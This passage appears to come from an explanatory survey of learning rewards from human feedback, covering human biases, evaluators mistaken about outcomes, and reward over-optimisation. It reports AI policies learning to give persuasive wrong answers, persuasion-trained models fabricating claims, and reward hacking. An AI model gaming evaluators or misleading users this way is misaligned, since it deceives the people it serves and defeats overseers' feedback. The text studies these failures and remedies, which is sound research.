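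Chan and colleagues found that rough assumptions can work. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), learners that estimated a simulated demonstrator's bias from data generally did better than learners that assumed a particular inaccurate bias, whether or not the rewards for some tasks were known.

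De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, suggests another assumption, which is that people's values have a rational structure. A machine could then infer some values from others. If the phone user cares about finishing a book, and constantly checking the phone prevents it, they have a reason to want to check less, even if they keep checking.

An observer can infer more about what a person values by assuming more about how the person behaves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss tends to zero, the observer can infer the preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing about the other actions. If the person's choices approach noisy rationality, the observer can also bound the error in the inferred reward. The bound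 depends on how often the person visited each state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies which errors in several standard models of behaviour are tolerable, but concludes that removing all ambiguity and error is unrealistic except perhaps in very narrow domains.

Some biases cannot be detected from behaviour alone. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who learns from experience but misperceives it in a fixed way. Suppose someone recognises 90% of good meals as good and mistakes 40% of bad ones for good. A café whose meals are good half the time will seem good 65% of the time, and one whose meals are good 80% of the time will seem good 80% of the time. An unbiased person with the same starting beliefs, choosing between cafés that really are good 65% and 80% of the time, makes the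 same choices with the same probabilities. No observer who sees only the choices can tell these two people apart, and the classifiers that Biechy and colleagues trained scored 50%.

Confirmation bias, where people discount bad experiences with options they already like, is easier to detect. When Biechy and colleagues made an option fail 16 times in a row in simulations, unbiased users usually abandoned it, while biased users usually kept choosing it. The same test can fail to detect a fixed misperception like the diner's. Biechy and colleagues also say that nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users, so practical tests would need consent and real counter-evidence.

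Labelled examples avoid the need for a theory of bias, but many may be needed. On a simulated task of picking up and placing an object, Schwarzer and colleagues inferred rewards from gestures that only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on those rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. The inference method had learned from 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With a harder kind of demonstration, the same amount of data gave 78%, while 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each gave 2%. The labels came from the simulator, where the true rewards were known, but labelling human behaviour would require finding out what people really wanted.

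### When people are mistaken about what happened

Suppose an assistant's users cannot check its answers. Each question has four candidate answers: one right, one persuasive but wrong, and two obviously wrong. Users always accept the persuasive wrong answer, accept the right one 80% of the time, and never accept the others. They smile at 90% of the answers they accept and 10% of those they reject.

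| Policy | Answers accepted | Smiles | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 45% | 46% | 25% |
| Always right | 80% | 74% | 100% |
| Always persuasive | 100% | 90% | 0% |

A decoder that treats a smile as success is right about acceptance 90% of the time. It uses the intended signal, unlike the decoder that recognised who was on camera. But the policy with the highest decoded return always picks the persuasive answer and never gives the correct one.

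The problem doesn't show up in the information objective. With random picks, smiles carry 0.44 bits about the question and the pick, slightly more than the 0.41 bits in the original example, where users knew the truth. But with random picks, the smiles carry only 0.08 bits about whether the answer was right.

Requiring conditional independence also leads a method to favour the wrong latent reward, namely whether the user accepted an answer instead of whether the answer was correct. Acceptance satisfies the assumption because once we know whether the user accepted the answer, the question and the pick tell us nothing more about the smile. Correctness violates it because a persuasive wrong answer gets more smiles than an obviously wrong one.

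Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour. They cite an earlier experiment in which people watching a video gave positive feedback because they thought a robot hand was grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. They represent a belief about behaviour as a list of features with strengths, such as how firmly the hand seems to hold the ball. The learner can then infer from the feedback how much people value the features they believe are present, and apply those values to the features that are actually present.

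Suppose correctness is the only feature in the example, and people believe its strength is 1 in the persuasive answer, 0.8 in the right one and 0 in the others. The acceptance rates match these strengths exactly, so people value correctness at 1. Applying this value to actual correctness gives the right answer a score of 1 and the persuasive one a score of 0.

This correction requires knowing both what evaluators believe and what happened. Lang and Forré relax the first requirement. An inexact belief model can still work if it is flexible enough to represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. But feedback cannot reveal the value of something evaluators never notice. If no reviewer spots a security hole in a program, the ratings contain no information about how much reviewers would mind it.

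Another remedy is to collect feedback later. *RLHS* (2025) found that feedback given at the end of an advice session often misrepresented how useful the advice was, and that training on it systematically pushed models away from users' goals. The paper proposes showing evaluators simulated consequences before they give feedback. If the users in the example learned the right answer before reacting, their smiles would again indicate whether the model's answer was correct. The method can only help with consequences that the simulation gets right.

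People can also be mistaken about what a machine will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of a car that can take a fast road along a cliff or a slower, safer one. Someone who expects perfect driving may prefer the cliff road, but it is dangerous to teach that preference to a car that drives imperfectly. A study with human participants confirmed that people's beliefs about a machine's abilities affect the preferences they express.

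### Training a policy on the decoder

A random pick is the persuasive answer a quarter of the time, but a trained policy learns to choose that answer more often. When answers are picked at random, one that gets a smile is right with probability 0.40. That probability falls to zero once the policy always chooses the persuasive answer.

Language models can learn to mislead in much the same way. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for shifting the beliefs of a simulated listener. With a stubborn listener, the average shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Over 100 training steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

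A reward can also fail by scoring a rare answer too highly. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the bad answer and 0 for the others, the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the bad answer scores highest. The reward still correlates positively with acceptability across the model's original answers.

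Training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation:

| Training | Share of bad answers | Learned reward | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

In over-optimisation, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward rises and then falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in language models in 2023. The true reward first grew with the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and original policies, then declined.

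Aouad and colleagues add the amount of preference data to this picture. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves a KL divergence of d from the original, using N comparisons, can gain at most

σ × √(2 × min(d, log(1 + 2pN)))

where p is the share of responses relevant to a typical prompt. The data limit has a simple explanation. N comparisons involve at most 2N responses, and the best of n normally distributed rewards exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n) on average. The limit on d comes from an inequality that holds for every t > 0, which says that the gain is at most d/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t = √(2d)/σ makes this as small as possible and gives σ√(2d).

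Extra data therefore raises the ceiling slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. The formula also suggests letting d grow with the logarithm of N, since moving further from the original policy risks over-optimisation.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human, trained much smaller reward models on its comparisons, and selected the best of N responses, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log N) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward reached, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in N. A curve in log N explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The experiment treated the large model's scores as the true reward, so it does not cover evaluators who are mistaken.

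Refitting the reward on new feedback can help. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated refitting slowed over-optimisation, though the gains shrank with each round. Refitting suits errors caused by missing data, because once bad answers make up 23% of the output, people will rate many of them and can correct their score. Schwarzer and colleagues found that their learned rewards could be exploited in regions without labels, and suggest labelling the states that the trained policy visits. Refitting would not fix the persuasion example, where training on new smiles would reinforce the original error.

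Refitting VI-IGL can also reverse a correct decoder. In the original smile example, once the assistant is right 80% of the time, users smile in 74% of rounds, so the rule for choosing the direction would pick the wrong one, as it did for the polite user. The designer can avoid this by continuing to collect some random rounds and using only those to choose the direction.

Compression, as in InfoRM, filters out only chance correlations, so it would keep persuasiveness, which does predict smiles. It can also create new weaknesses, because a policy can change anything that the reward ignores. For example, if a reward model discards length because length barely affected the original choices, the reward won't penalise the policy for writing answers far longer than anyone wants.
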